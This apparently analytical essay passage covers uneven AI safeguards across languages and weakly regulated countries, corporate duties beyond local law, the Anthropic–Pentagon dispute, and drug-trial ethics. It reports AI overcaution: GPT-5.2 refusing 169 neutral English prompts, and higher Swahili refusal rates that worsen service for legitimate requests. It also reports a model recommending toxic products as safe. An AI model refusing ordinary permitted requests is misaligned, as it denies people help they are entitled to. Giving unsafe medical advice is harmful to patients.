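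Few results exist for 2026 models, and none of these studies covers the strongest models available in December. The most recent, *PowerBench* (2026), was published in October and tested 22 models in eight languages on requests that would shift power between people or institutions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 refused 13.9 percent of the requests in English and 26.4 percent in Swahili, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 6.8 percent in English and 11.7 percent in Swahili. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused almost nothing in any language. Two weaker models refused 86 and 48 percent of the Swahili requests, against 8 and 18 percent in English, but their Swahili was unusable. A higher refusal rate does not necessarily make Swahili speakers safer, and it gives them worse service when their requests are legitimate.

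Uneven safeguards can also disadvantage English speakers. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. More than half of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. GPT-5.2 had probably learned to react to certain English words, whatever the sentence meant.

The evidence suggests that a model's behaviour in English does not show how it will behave in another language. English results can overstate or understate how well its safeguards work there. A clinic whose patients write in Yoruba therefore needs test results in Yoruba for the model version it uses.

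### Advice that does not fit local services

Tests of whether an AI system refuses harmful requests leave out most of what a clinic's patients ask. The mother who gave her child too much paracetamol meant no harm, and she needed a correct answer she could act on, not a refusal.

Suppose she had noticed the mistake and asked the chatbot what to do, and it told her in flawless local language to call an ambulance and ask the hospital for acetylcysteine, the antidote to paracetamol. A doctor in Berlin would approve of that advice, but if her town has no ambulance service and its hospital doesn't stock the drug, she may lose hours waiting and then have to travel anyway. The chatbot would do better to tell her to leave at once by any transport she can find, and to have someone phone ahead to find a hospital with the antidote.

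Many safeguards work by referring people to someone else. When a chatbot declines to discuss suicide methods and gives the number of a crisis line, the safeguard depends on someone answering the call. In a country without a crisis line, the person gets only a refusal. Training the chatbot further in the local language would not close this gap, because it comes from the missing service.

Direct evidence on how often this happens is scarce, partly because common tests would not detect it. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) point out that a health test translated from English may leave out the questions Indian patients have about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. They also recommend testing whether a Tagalog reproductive health chatbot fits conditions in the Philippines, as well as testing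 its Tagalog. A grader who knows the language but not the district would probably mark the ambulance answer as correct.

One study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues found that an open-weight OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, supported by the mobile operators' association GSMA, contains 4,216 tests that reliably produce harmful answers in African languages or settings. About 325 of them (7.7 percent) produce unsafe medical advice. Because the benchmark kept only tests that produced harmful answers, it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

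The same answer can also be more dangerous where institutions are missing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country that doesn't control access to biological materials, where information that is low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. If a developer judges an answer harmless because it assumes laboratory suppliers will check their buyers, that judgment may be wrong in countries without such checks.

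A developer can't keep track of ambulances and pharmacy stock in every district, but the clinic can do so for its own district and could put the local telephone numbers and stock list into the chatbot's standing instructions. The deployer is therefore responsible for much of this problem, although the developer still has to train the chatbot to ask where the user is, or to say that it has no information about what is available there.

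### What developers have promised and what they test

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, leading AI companies made two voluntary pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One was to publish aggregated data on how people use AI. The other was to strengthen the testing of their systems in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers among the signatories. It does not name xAI or any Chinese company, though its list may be incomplete.

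The testing pledge is a weak safeguard, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". India's IT ministry described the pledge's aim as "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A company could therefore honour it by checking that its model answers farming questions well in Telugu, without checking what the model refuses. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme. Bhatia and colleagues call for independent tests and regular publication of the results, so that the pledge doesn't become a formality.

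Most safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that only seven focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks they reviewed. Researchers evidently can collect material in these languages, but they have used it more to test what models can do than to test whether they are safe. The safety tests largely omit many languages of sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia and many Indigenous languages of the Americas.

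Filters around the model need separate tests, because a request in Yoruba might get past the model, the filter or both. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a model that sorts content as safe or unsafe. OpenAI tested the model's language skills with a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, but acknowledged that this does not directly measure how well it sorts content. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built a more direct test from queries written by 155 specialists in healthcare and other sensitive fields. They ran it on 15 models, eight of them built as filters, and concluded that English-centred benchmarks overestimate how safe models are in other languages.

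### Equal rules and equal protection

Under the uniform standard, "the same safeguards" could mean the same procedures or the same level of protection. A developer that runs one set of safety tests in English and then sells the model in Berlin and Lagos has followed the same procedure for both cities. If the model then refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests in German but only 60 of 100 in Yoruba, people who write in Yoruba are less protected, even though the developer never decided to treat them differently.

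Protecting speakers of every language equally would take more work for some languages than for others. For Yoruba, the developer would have to pay speakers to write tests and rate answers, and perhaps add a filter or advise clinics to have a person check the replies. This resembles the compensating standard, except that the extra work makes up for a weakness in the product and not for a missing regulator. A company that varied its safeguards only by country would overlook that a Somali speaker in Berlin gets the same poor Somali answers as one in Mogadishu, and that an English speaker in Lagos gets the same refusals as one in London.

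No company will do this fully for 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full capability in priority languages, basic capability in others and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. That may be realistic, but it accepts lasting inequality, and many speakers of the lowest-tier languages are likely to lack a regulator too. Publishing results for each language, which the brief also recommends, would at least let a clinic in Lagos check whether anyone had tested the model in Yoruba before offering the chatbot to patients. Without such results, the developer may never learn that its model's refusals fail in a country with no incident reporting and few company moderators who read the language.

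## Does a company owe people more than local law requires?

A company owes people at least some things that local law does not require. Even the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits, held that it must compete without deception or fraud, and he did not make that depend on a statute. It is much less clear whether a company operating in a country with no regulator must also do a regulator's work by looking for faults and recording injuries, as the compensating standard requires.

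### Profit within the rules

Friedman's *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970) gives the classic argument for leaving social aims beyond what the law requires to governments. A company's executives work for its owners, who usually want as much profit as the rules of society permit. An executive who spends more on a social aim than the law or the company's interest requires is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds. When elected governments tax and spend, legislatures and courts oversee them. The executive would be "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist" without having been elected.

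One of Friedman's examples is a company that cuts pollution further than the law requires. A developer looks similar if it pays Yoruba speakers to look for dosing errors when no law requires it and no customer will pay for it. On Friedman's view, the developer is spending its shareholders' money on Nigerian public health.

Friedman's rule is still stricter than the local-law standard, because it requires executives to respect the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". A developer that has never tested its model in Yoruba, and lets a clinic in Lagos believe otherwise, breaks the rule against deception even if Nigerian law permits it. Friedman also accepts spending that serves the company's long-run interest, so a developer may pay for the tests if it fears that a scandal in Lagos would drive away customers in London.

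Friedman's reference to ethical custom creates a difficulty for his argument, because customs nearly everywhere condemn injuring strangers to save money, yet he counts a polluter's extra spending to reduce pollution as a tax. He also assumes a working political system. He writes that people who want companies to do more have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and should not get their way by other means. That reply suits Nigeria less well than a country whose parliament has considered the matter, because Nigerians cannot vote for the US Congress, the legislature with the most power over an American developer.

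### Duties that hold everywhere

Later business ethicists tried to specify the duties that Friedman left to custom. In *The Ethics of International Business* (1989), Thomas Donaldson listed ten rights that companies must honour in every country, including physical security, subsistence and a minimal education. He argued that companies must not deprive anyone of these rights and must help protect some of them, but that, unlike governments, they need not aid people whom others have deprived. By this standard, the developer in the provincial clinic case would have to protect patients from its own chatbot, but would not have to pay for the town's hospital.

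Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee left more room for local custom in *Ties That Bind* (1999). They called the most basic principles "hypernorms" and used them to judge all other norms. Within those limits, each community has a "moral free space" in which it may set its own rules, if its members really accept them and can leave. A country might let chatbots name doses or reserve that for pharmacists, and a foreign company should respect either choice. Hiding known overdoses would fall outside the free space. Treating the absence of a rule as a local norm arguably would too, because the community hasn't accepted any such norm.

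Richard De George came closer to the compensating standard in *Competing with Integrity in International Business* (1993). His first guidelines for multinational companies are to do no intentional direct harm and to produce more good than harm for the host country. He also says companies should help the local government build fair "background institutions", meaning the laws and public bodies that keep business in check. Under his guidelines, a company that brings dangerous technology into a poorer country must redesign it so people there can operate it safely. For a chatbot, that could mean training it to ask whether the user's town has an ambulance before it recommends calling one.

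Henry Shue's "Exporting Hazards" (1981) considers a company that moves a dangerous process to a poor country because the government there does not require the costly protections required at home. Shue's argument relies on a single duty, which is that the company may not hold down its costs by inflicting serious harm it could prevent. He argues that neither the foreign government's permission nor the jobs the plant brings change this.

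Governments of that period mostly dealt with dangerous exports by giving notice. The Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that about half a dozen US laws required exporters to notify the importing government, or get its consent, before shipping products that were banned or severely restricted in the US. It considered this only a partial answer for developing countries. Notice helps when someone in the importing country can assess the product, so a warning about an AI model's dosing errors would be of little use to a ministry with no staff to review it.

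A worldwide minimum became an official standard in 2011, when the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's human rights and should address any harm in which they are involved. According to the official commentary, this responsibility applies wherever a company operates, whether or not the state meets its own obligations, and exists "over and above compliance with national laws".

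Under Principle 23, companies should obey the applicable law and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* explains that if national law falls below those rights, companies should follow the higher standard. If the law conflicts with those rights, companies should honour them as far as the law allows. Such conflicts are rare in a country without an AI law. Nothing there forbids a clinic from keeping a register of its chatbot's errors, so the clinic and the developer can follow the higher standard.

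Other parts of the Principles make it harder for a developer to blame its customers. A company's "activities" include what it fails to do. If its product is linked to harm through a business partner, it should use whatever influence it has over that partner. A developer could, for instance, give a clinic access to the model only if a pharmacist checks doses for small children.

The Principles do not call for companies to replace the state, which keeps its own duty to protect people. They also carry no penalty, so a company that ignores them has little to fear unless a lawsuit or a binding agreement gives them force. They give little guidance on how much a developer should spend on finding faults it does not yet know about, so the compensating standard needs a separate argument on that point.

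### The argument for compensating safeguards

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies have a duty not to harm people, and this duty does not come from statute.
2. Outside oversight finds faults in products and gets them corrected.
3. Without oversight, the same fault harms more people before anyone corrects it.
4. Whoever profits from a product and can cheaply prevent this extra harm should do so.

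If all four are true, a company that sells where nobody oversees it should add safeguards until the extra harm is gone, or until removing more of it stops being cheap.

### What the duty not to harm requires

Few people would deny that companies have a duty not to harm others, even where no statute requires it. Poisoning a stranger was wrong before any parliament prohibited it. It is harder to decide what counts as harming someone when a product sometimes fails. Medicines and doctors injure some patients, so a chatbot's mistake does not necessarily mean that its developer has wronged anyone. The duty makes more sense as a duty not to expose people to unreasonable risk, meaning risk that the company could reduce at modest cost.

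Countries can reasonably differ over how much risk is too much. Where there are few doctors, people may prefer a chatbot that is sometimes wrong to no advice at all, and a company that withholds the chatbot may leave them worse off. But individual patients' consent is not enough to justify offering the chatbot, because people with no alternative may accept terms that exploit them.

One objection is that a foreign company should not be the one deciding what it owes people beyond local law. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, warn that people in the Global South increasingly have to live with rules and AI systems designed around Western assumptions. Providers decide in advance how people may use a model, and users in Africa or South America have little say. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, says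 that governments now writing AI rules are protecting their "agency, sovereignty, and dignity".

The objection is persuasive against safeguards that take options away. If a developer trained its model not to discuss contraception in countries without an AI law, it would be imposing its own judgement on millions of adults. But most safeguards that would replace missing oversight, such as a telephone line for complaints, a register of errors or a fund for injured patients, take nothing away from anyone.

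A missing law is also weak evidence of what a country wants. A parliament that has debated medical chatbots and permitted them has made a choice that companies should respect, but many parliaments have never discussed them. Gwagwa and Mollema expect disadvantaged groups to suffer most from a lack of regulation, and they call for an international consensus that includes the Global South. A developer can ask nurses and patients in Lagos what worries them before that consensus exists. Under the UN Principles, companies should already consult the people they may affect and take language barriers into account.

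### How much oversight really finds

The argument assumes that regulators find faults and get companies to correct them. The Grok case gives this assumption mixed support. X restricted the Grok account's image editing within days of Ofcom opening its investigation, long before Ofcom reached any conclusion. But two countries had just blocked Grok and newspapers were covering the story heavily, so nobody can tell how much the investigation contributed.

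Existing rules also don't cover many ordinary injuries, and California's wouldn't cover the child's overdose. A developer that tried to give Nigerian patients the protection Californians get from AI regulators might therefore have little to add for this kind of harm. Matching the EU's rules on serious incidents would demand more. Nobody seems to have measured how many days sooner a typical fault is fixed when there is an AI regulator, and the size of a company's duty to make up for not having one depends on that number.

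### What late detection costs

An invented example shows why the number matters. A fault in a medicine chatbot injures two patients a day. In a country with incident reporting, hospitals raise the alarm and the developer corrects the fault after 10 days, by which time it has injured 20 people. In a country without reporting, the fault lasts 200 days and injures 400. The calculation is simple:

people harmed = people harmed per day × days until correction

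The company can reduce injuries in the second country to 20 by making the product safer, finding the fault sooner, or doing some of each.

| Situation | Harmed per day | Days until correction | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reporting | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| No reporting, no extra safeguards | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| No reporting, fault rate cut twentyfold | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |
| No reporting, company finds faults sooner | 2 | 10 | 20 |
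| No reporting, some of each | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |

Cutting the fault rate twentyfold is hard, because the developer has presumably already corrected the errors it knew how to find before release and the rest are ones it didn't foresee. Finding faults sooner often takes more ordinary work. For example, a clinic could phone parents two days after they ask about a dose, and the developer could collect the answers from every clinic that uses the model.

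Finding faults sooner has another advantage when a company learns about them mainly from the people they injure. Suppose the developer investigates once it has received four reports. If one injury in five leads to a report, the fault will injure about 20 people before the fourth report arrives, which takes 10 days at two injuries a day. If only one injury in a hundred leads to a report, it will injure about 400 people over 200 days. In general:

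people harmed before detection = reports needed ÷ share of injuries reported

The daily injury rate no longer appears in the formula. If the company makes the fault twenty times rarer but still hears of only one injury in a hundred, it will wait about eleven years for the fourth report, and the fault will by then have injured the same 400 people. The safer product is still better, because it injures about 37 people in a year instead of 400 in 200 days, which leaves time for someone to discover the fault in another way. But a company that relies on complaints has to make complaining easier if it wants to keep the total down.

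The example treats each country separately, which is the weakest point in the claim that missing oversight leads to more harm. If a fault in a shared model injures patients in Berlin and Lagos, a report filed in Germany can lead to a fix for both cities after 10 days.

Foreign oversight cannot help with a fault that never appears in Germany. The model may misread a Yoruba word for a spoon measure, misstate the strength of a syrup sold only in Nigerian pharmacies, or send a patient to an ambulance service that does not exist. The clinic may also have introduced the fault through its instructions to the chatbot. A developer therefore need not duplicate everything a German regulator does. It should put its extra effort into local faults, which it can find only by testing in the local language and listening to local patients.

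### Who should pay, and how much

The last premise combines profit with the ability to prevent harm cheaply, and that ability matters more. A charity that ran the medicine chatbot at a loss would still have to correct a dosing error it could easily fix. Profit is relevant to who should bear the cost. If a developer earns money in Nigeria partly because it has no inspections or reporting to pay for there, it seems unfair to let patients' health suffer because of that saving.

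The "cheaply" condition is harder to meet in small countries. Suppose, as in the example, that a staffed complaints line costs $190,000 a year and prevents 380 injuries. That is $500 per injury prevented, which is hardly too much for a large developer. In a country with a twentieth as many patients, the same line prevents 19 injuries at $10,000 each. The developer might then share one line among several countries that speak the same language, or pay hospitals to report what they see. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do even this if it doesn't know that a clinic is using the model, so most of the duty then falls on the clinic.

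Competition raises the cost further. Friedman warned that customers can desert a conscientious company for "less scrupulous" ones. If a careful developer adds the cost of monitoring to its price and half the clinics switch to a rival that does no monitoring, the patients of those clinics are less safe than before. This is a reason to choose safeguards that customers barely notice, or to agree on safeguards with competitors. But it is still unacceptable for the developer to cause injuries it could prevent, just as it is unacceptable for a pharmacist to sell contaminated syrup even if the shop next door does.

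The risk of losing business is greatest when a safeguard stops a powerful customer from doing something it wants to do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was in that position in 2026.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The phrase makes local law the only limit on how his department uses AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, his department would label it a supply chain risk, or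 might invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive refused, and his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gives different reasons for the limits on surveillance and weapons. On surveillance, he argues that the law has fallen behind, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, his main reason is that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. A developer is well placed to judge the reliability of its own product but has no special authority on what surveillance law should be, so the surveillance limit is more open to the charge that a company is making policy.

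The department made that charge forcefully. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Fortune (2026) reported. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Officials also feared interference during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department before it acted that the company did not object to that use.

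The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, put the democratic argument more carefully. It argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection to unelected companies making rules is strongest here, because an elected government had considered the question and decided it. The objection is much weaker against a developer that keeps a register of overdoses in a country where no official has considered the matter.

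Even in the American case, declining to sell differs from making law. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another contractor and offered to help it switch, and Congress remained free to legislate. But this distinction holds only while the customer can buy from another supplier. A company that supplied the only usable model would come much closer to having the veto that Hegseth described.

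Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted the "any lawful purpose" terms by the time Anthropic refused, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Anthropic's limits may therefore have changed who supplied the department more than what the department could do. The limits were still expensive for Anthropic. After President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

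Two courts have since reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but accepted that the department may choose its own vendors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain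 risk*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Both rulings concern what a government may do to a supplier that insists on limits like Anthropic's two, and neither decides whether Anthropic owed those limits to anyone. The appeals court's decision makes it riskier for other developers to refuse a government something that the law permits.

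The limits were also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use, so it had to rely on the department to keep its promise. Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* argues that protections built into the model would guard human rights better than terms negotiated in a contract. Shany also points out that the surveillance limit was narrow. It protected Americans, while Amodei's statement supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and international human rights standards apply to foreign surveillance too. Anthropic had gone further than US law required, but its surveillance limit did not protect a person in Lagos.

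## What do drug trials abroad teach about standards under weak oversight?

Drug trials abroad show that paperwork for a distant regulator protects nobody if no one checks it, and that giving people more than they would otherwise get does not settle what they are owed. The evidence comes mainly from two disputes of the 1990s. In one, Pfizer tested an antibiotic on Nigerian children during an epidemic. In the other, researchers gave placebos to pregnant women with HIV, although doctors in rich countries already had a drug that protected babies from infection.

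### Pfizer's trial in Kano

In 1996 an epidemic of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, struck Nigeria. According to Pfizer, it affected more than 100,000 people and killed at least 12,000 in six months. In the northern city of Kano, the charity Doctors Without Borders was treating patients with chloramphenicol, a generic antibiotic that the World Health Organization endorsed for poor countries. Pfizer took no more than six weeks after learning of the outbreak to plan a trial in which children there would take its new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (Trovan), by mouth (Lee, 2013). Planning such a trial in the United States would have taken about a year or longer, according to *Economics and industry do not mean ethical conduct in clinical trials*.

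Pfizer enrolled 200 children and gave half of them trovafloxacin and half ceftriaxone, an established treatment. Five children died in the trovafloxacin group and six in the ceftriaxone group, and Pfizer has not reported the outcomes of ten children, according to Lenzer (2011), in *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial*. With groups this small, a difference of one death doesn't show which drug is safer, and the missing outcomes could reverse it. Pfizer also acknowledged in 2007 that it had given some children only a third of the recommended dose of ceftriaxone because the injections were "too painful". Underdosing a comparison group can make a new drug look better than it is.

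The deaths therefore don't show that Trovan harmed the children, and *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*, Deseret News' reprint of a 2006 Washington Post report, notes that there is no evidence that it did. The strongest criticisms concern what the families knew and who had approved the trial. A panel of Nigerian medical experts found no record that Pfizer had told the children or their parents about the experiment. Families also say nobody told them that free, effective treatment was available at the same hospital. Pfizer says that local nurses explained the trial, that parents consented verbally and that the Nigerian government knew about it. The panel concluded that the government had never authorised the trial, and the former head of Nigeria's drug agency told the panel that the agency hadn't known about it.

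The United States had a rule meant to prevent this. A company that sought approval for a drug using foreign data had to show that an ethics committee had reviewed the research in advance. Pfizer gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, an approval letter from the Kano hospital dated 28 March 1996, a week before the trial began. The Washington Post found that the hospital had no ethics committee at the time. Abdulhamid Isa Dutse, the Kano doctor named as principal investigator, admitted to the panel that he had written the letter after the experiment and backdated it. Pfizer later called the letter "incorrect" and said it had believed at the time that the trial followed proper procedure. The panel found that researchers from Pfizer's US office controlled the trial and that Dutse was in charge "only by name".

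The public learned of the trial in December 2000, when The Washington Post wrote about it. The Nigerian panel's report then stayed secret for five years, until the newspaper obtained a copy.

### The lawsuits and the polio boycott

In 2001 some of the families sued Pfizer in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, a law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over violations of international law. They argued that testing a drug on people without their informed consent is such a violation. A judge dismissed the suit in 2005, and a divided appeals court revived it in January 2009. Pfizer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009) argued that the statute did not cover a private company in these circumstances, because the families did not allege that the Nigerian government knew of any failure to obtain consent. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in *Pfizer Inc. v. Abdullahi* (2010).

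By then Pfizer had settled with Kano State for up to $75 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Up to $35 million was for participants, $30 million for health projects and $10 million for the state's legal costs. The remaining plaintiffs settled in 2011, which ended all the litigation in both countries, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer Settles Lawsuits Over Drug Trials on Children in Nigeria*, so no court decided what had happened in the hospital.

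Four families whose children had died received $175,000 each in August 2011, fifteen years after the trial. More than 500 people had sought compensation for a trial with 200 participants, and Pfizer argued that only DNA tests could identify the actual participants. Lenzer reports that some families dropped their lawsuits because they feared the tests were another secret experiment. Signed consent records would probably have settled many of these claims.

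The trial may also have harmed children who took no part in it. In 2003 the leaders of Kano and two other northern states told parents to refuse polio vaccination, and Kano's boycott lasted 11 months. One of its leading supporters, the physician Datti Ahmed, cited "the Pfizer scandal, when our people were used as guinea pigs". The virus later spread from Nigeria as far as Indonesia and paralysed more than 1,500 children. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) lists the trial as one cause among several, including the Iraq war, old fears about population control and rivalry between political parties, and nobody knows how many cases of polio the trial caused, if any.

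### The placebo trials on HIV

The HIV trials had public sponsors and approval from ethics committees, yet they caused a fiercer argument among doctors. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France had shown that the drug zidovudine (AZT) could prevent most mother-to-baby infections. *Zidovudine for the Prevention of HIV Transmission from Mother to Infant* reports a 67.5 percent reduction, based on 364 births. Women started the drug between the 14th and 34th week of pregnancy, took it five times a day, and received it by drip during labour. Their babies then took a syrup every six hours for six weeks. This course cost about $800, according to The New York Review of Books, compared with about $50 for the shorter courses researchers hoped to use in poorer countries.

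Researchers in sub-Saharan Africa, Thailand and elsewhere tested whether a short course worked by giving it to some women and a placebo to others. At least nine of the trials had US government funding, five had money from other governments and one had money from the United Nations, according to Studdert and Brennan's *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998).

In September 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the American advocacy group Public Citizen condemned the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trials tested whether a short course was better than nothing. Lurie and Wolfe argued that the researchers should have tested whether it was about as good as the full course, a design in which every woman gets an active drug.

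*The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, an editorial by Angell in the same issue, compared the trials to the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service observed 412 poor Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972, and left them untreated even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of both projects argued that the subjects would have received no treatment anyway. At the time, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, promised every patient in a study the "best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". Angell took this to mean the best treatment anywhere, and warned that replacing "best" with "local" would invite companies and governments to do research in poor countries that they could not do at home. Angell also thought informed consent was not enough protection, because researchers know so much more than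 their subjects.

Varmus and Satcher, who headed the two US agencies that funded much of the research, defended it in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that placebo trials give definitive answers about a treatment's safety and effectiveness in the place where people will use it. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*, they also said that the full course needed frequent medical monitoring that developing countries could not provide, and that placebos would produce an answer sooner and so spare more infants. Some local researchers also defended the research. Edward Mbidde, who chaired a Ugandan AIDS research committee, said that Ugandans were running the Ugandan trials for the good of their own people.

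### What the HIV trials found

The first answer came in February 1998, when CDC's *Short-Course Regimen of AZT Proven Effective in Reducing Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998) announced that a short course of AZT had halved mother-to-child transmission of HIV in Thailand. *Short-Course Zidovudine for Perinatal HIV-1 Transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999) reports that 9.4 percent of babies whose mothers took the drug became infected, compared with 18.9 percent of those whose mothers took the placebo.

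The placebo group kept the Bangkok researchers from overestimating the treatment's benefit. In the American and French trial, about 25.5 percent of the untreated babies were infected. If the Bangkok researchers had used that figure instead of their own placebo group, they would have concluded that the short course prevented 63 percent of infections, when it prevented about 50 percent. The local setting also mattered in that the women in Bangkok did not breastfeed. A trial in Côte d'Ivoire, where women did, found a reduction of only 37 percent.

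But the critics were right that researchers could learn a great deal without a placebo. In *A trial of shortened zidovudine regimens to prevent mother-to-child transmission*, Lallemant and colleagues (2000) compared four courses of different lengths in Thailand, although the US National Institutes of Health had pressed them to include a placebo group. They dropped the shortest course after the first interim analysis because it protected babies less well, and found the other three about equally effective. Their results appeared later than those from the Bangkok trial, but their trial also started later, so the dates don't show which design is faster.

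The Bangkok result also gave researchers elsewhere an affordable treatment to offer. Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in the Lancet Detailing Unethical Nevirapine (Viramune) Trials*, complained that another trial kept enrolling women for 14 months afterwards without giving them any HIV drugs before labour. Even someone who accepts local care as the standard has to keep asking what that care could include.

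### The best care anywhere or the care people would otherwise get

Both sides could cite the Bangkok figures. Of 392 babies with test results, 55 became infected, 18 in the zidovudine group and 37 in the placebo group. The table compares that total with the number who would probably have become infected if all the mothers had received the same care. The last row assumes that the full course would have worked as well in Bangkok as in the United States and France.

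| Care given to the mothers of 392 babies | Babies infected |
|---|---|
| No drug | about 74 |
| The trial, with half on the short course and half on placebo | 55 |
| Short course for all | about 37 |
| Full course for all | about 24 |

Compared with no drug at all, the trial spared about 19 babies. Compared with the best care anywhere, it left about 31 more infected.

The case for the local comparison is that the trial did not cause the women's lack of treatment, and that a short course was the only treatment their countries might be able to afford. The case against is that local care was poor partly because drug companies charged more than governments could pay. Lurie and Wolfe argued that nobody had decided on medical grounds to leave these women untreated, and that manufacturers usually supply zidovudine free for trials, so its price was no reason to withhold it from a few hundred participants.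 A purely local standard also requires the least of researchers where health services are worst.

The choice of comparison hardly matters in the Kano trial. Children at the same hospital were already getting an effective antibiotic for free, so a family that refused the trial would have lost nothing. The trial's main failings, over consent and approval, would have been the same under either standard.

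Holding drug trials to the best care available anywhere is roughly like holding an AI developer to the same standard everywhere. If the comparison is with local care instead, a clinic's chatbot only has to be better than the advice patients would otherwise get, which may be none.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

In 2001 a Pennsylvania company asked the FDA to support a trial in Latin America of a drug for premature babies with a lung disease. Half the babies would have received a placebo, although established drugs existed and doctors in the United States would have considered a placebo unethical. The hospitals could not afford those drugs, and the company offered to improve their equipment. Every baby's chances would probably have been better with the trial than without it, and most parents would presumably have agreed to it, but many people still thought the plan exploited the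 families.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer examined this kind of case in *Exploitation* (1996) and later work on clinical research. To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, and Wertheimer accepted that this can happen in a deal that leaves both sides better off and to which both agree. It is hard to say what is wrong with such a deal:

1. The company may stay out of the country altogether.
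2. The trial makes the participants better off than if the company stayed out, and they consent to it.
3. A deal that benefits everyone involved, with their consent, can't be morally worse than no deal.

If all three are true, the trial can't be worse than something the company is allowed to do. Wertheimer still thought the terms of such a deal could be unfair, but he was wary of banning it, because a ban may hurt the exploited people most.

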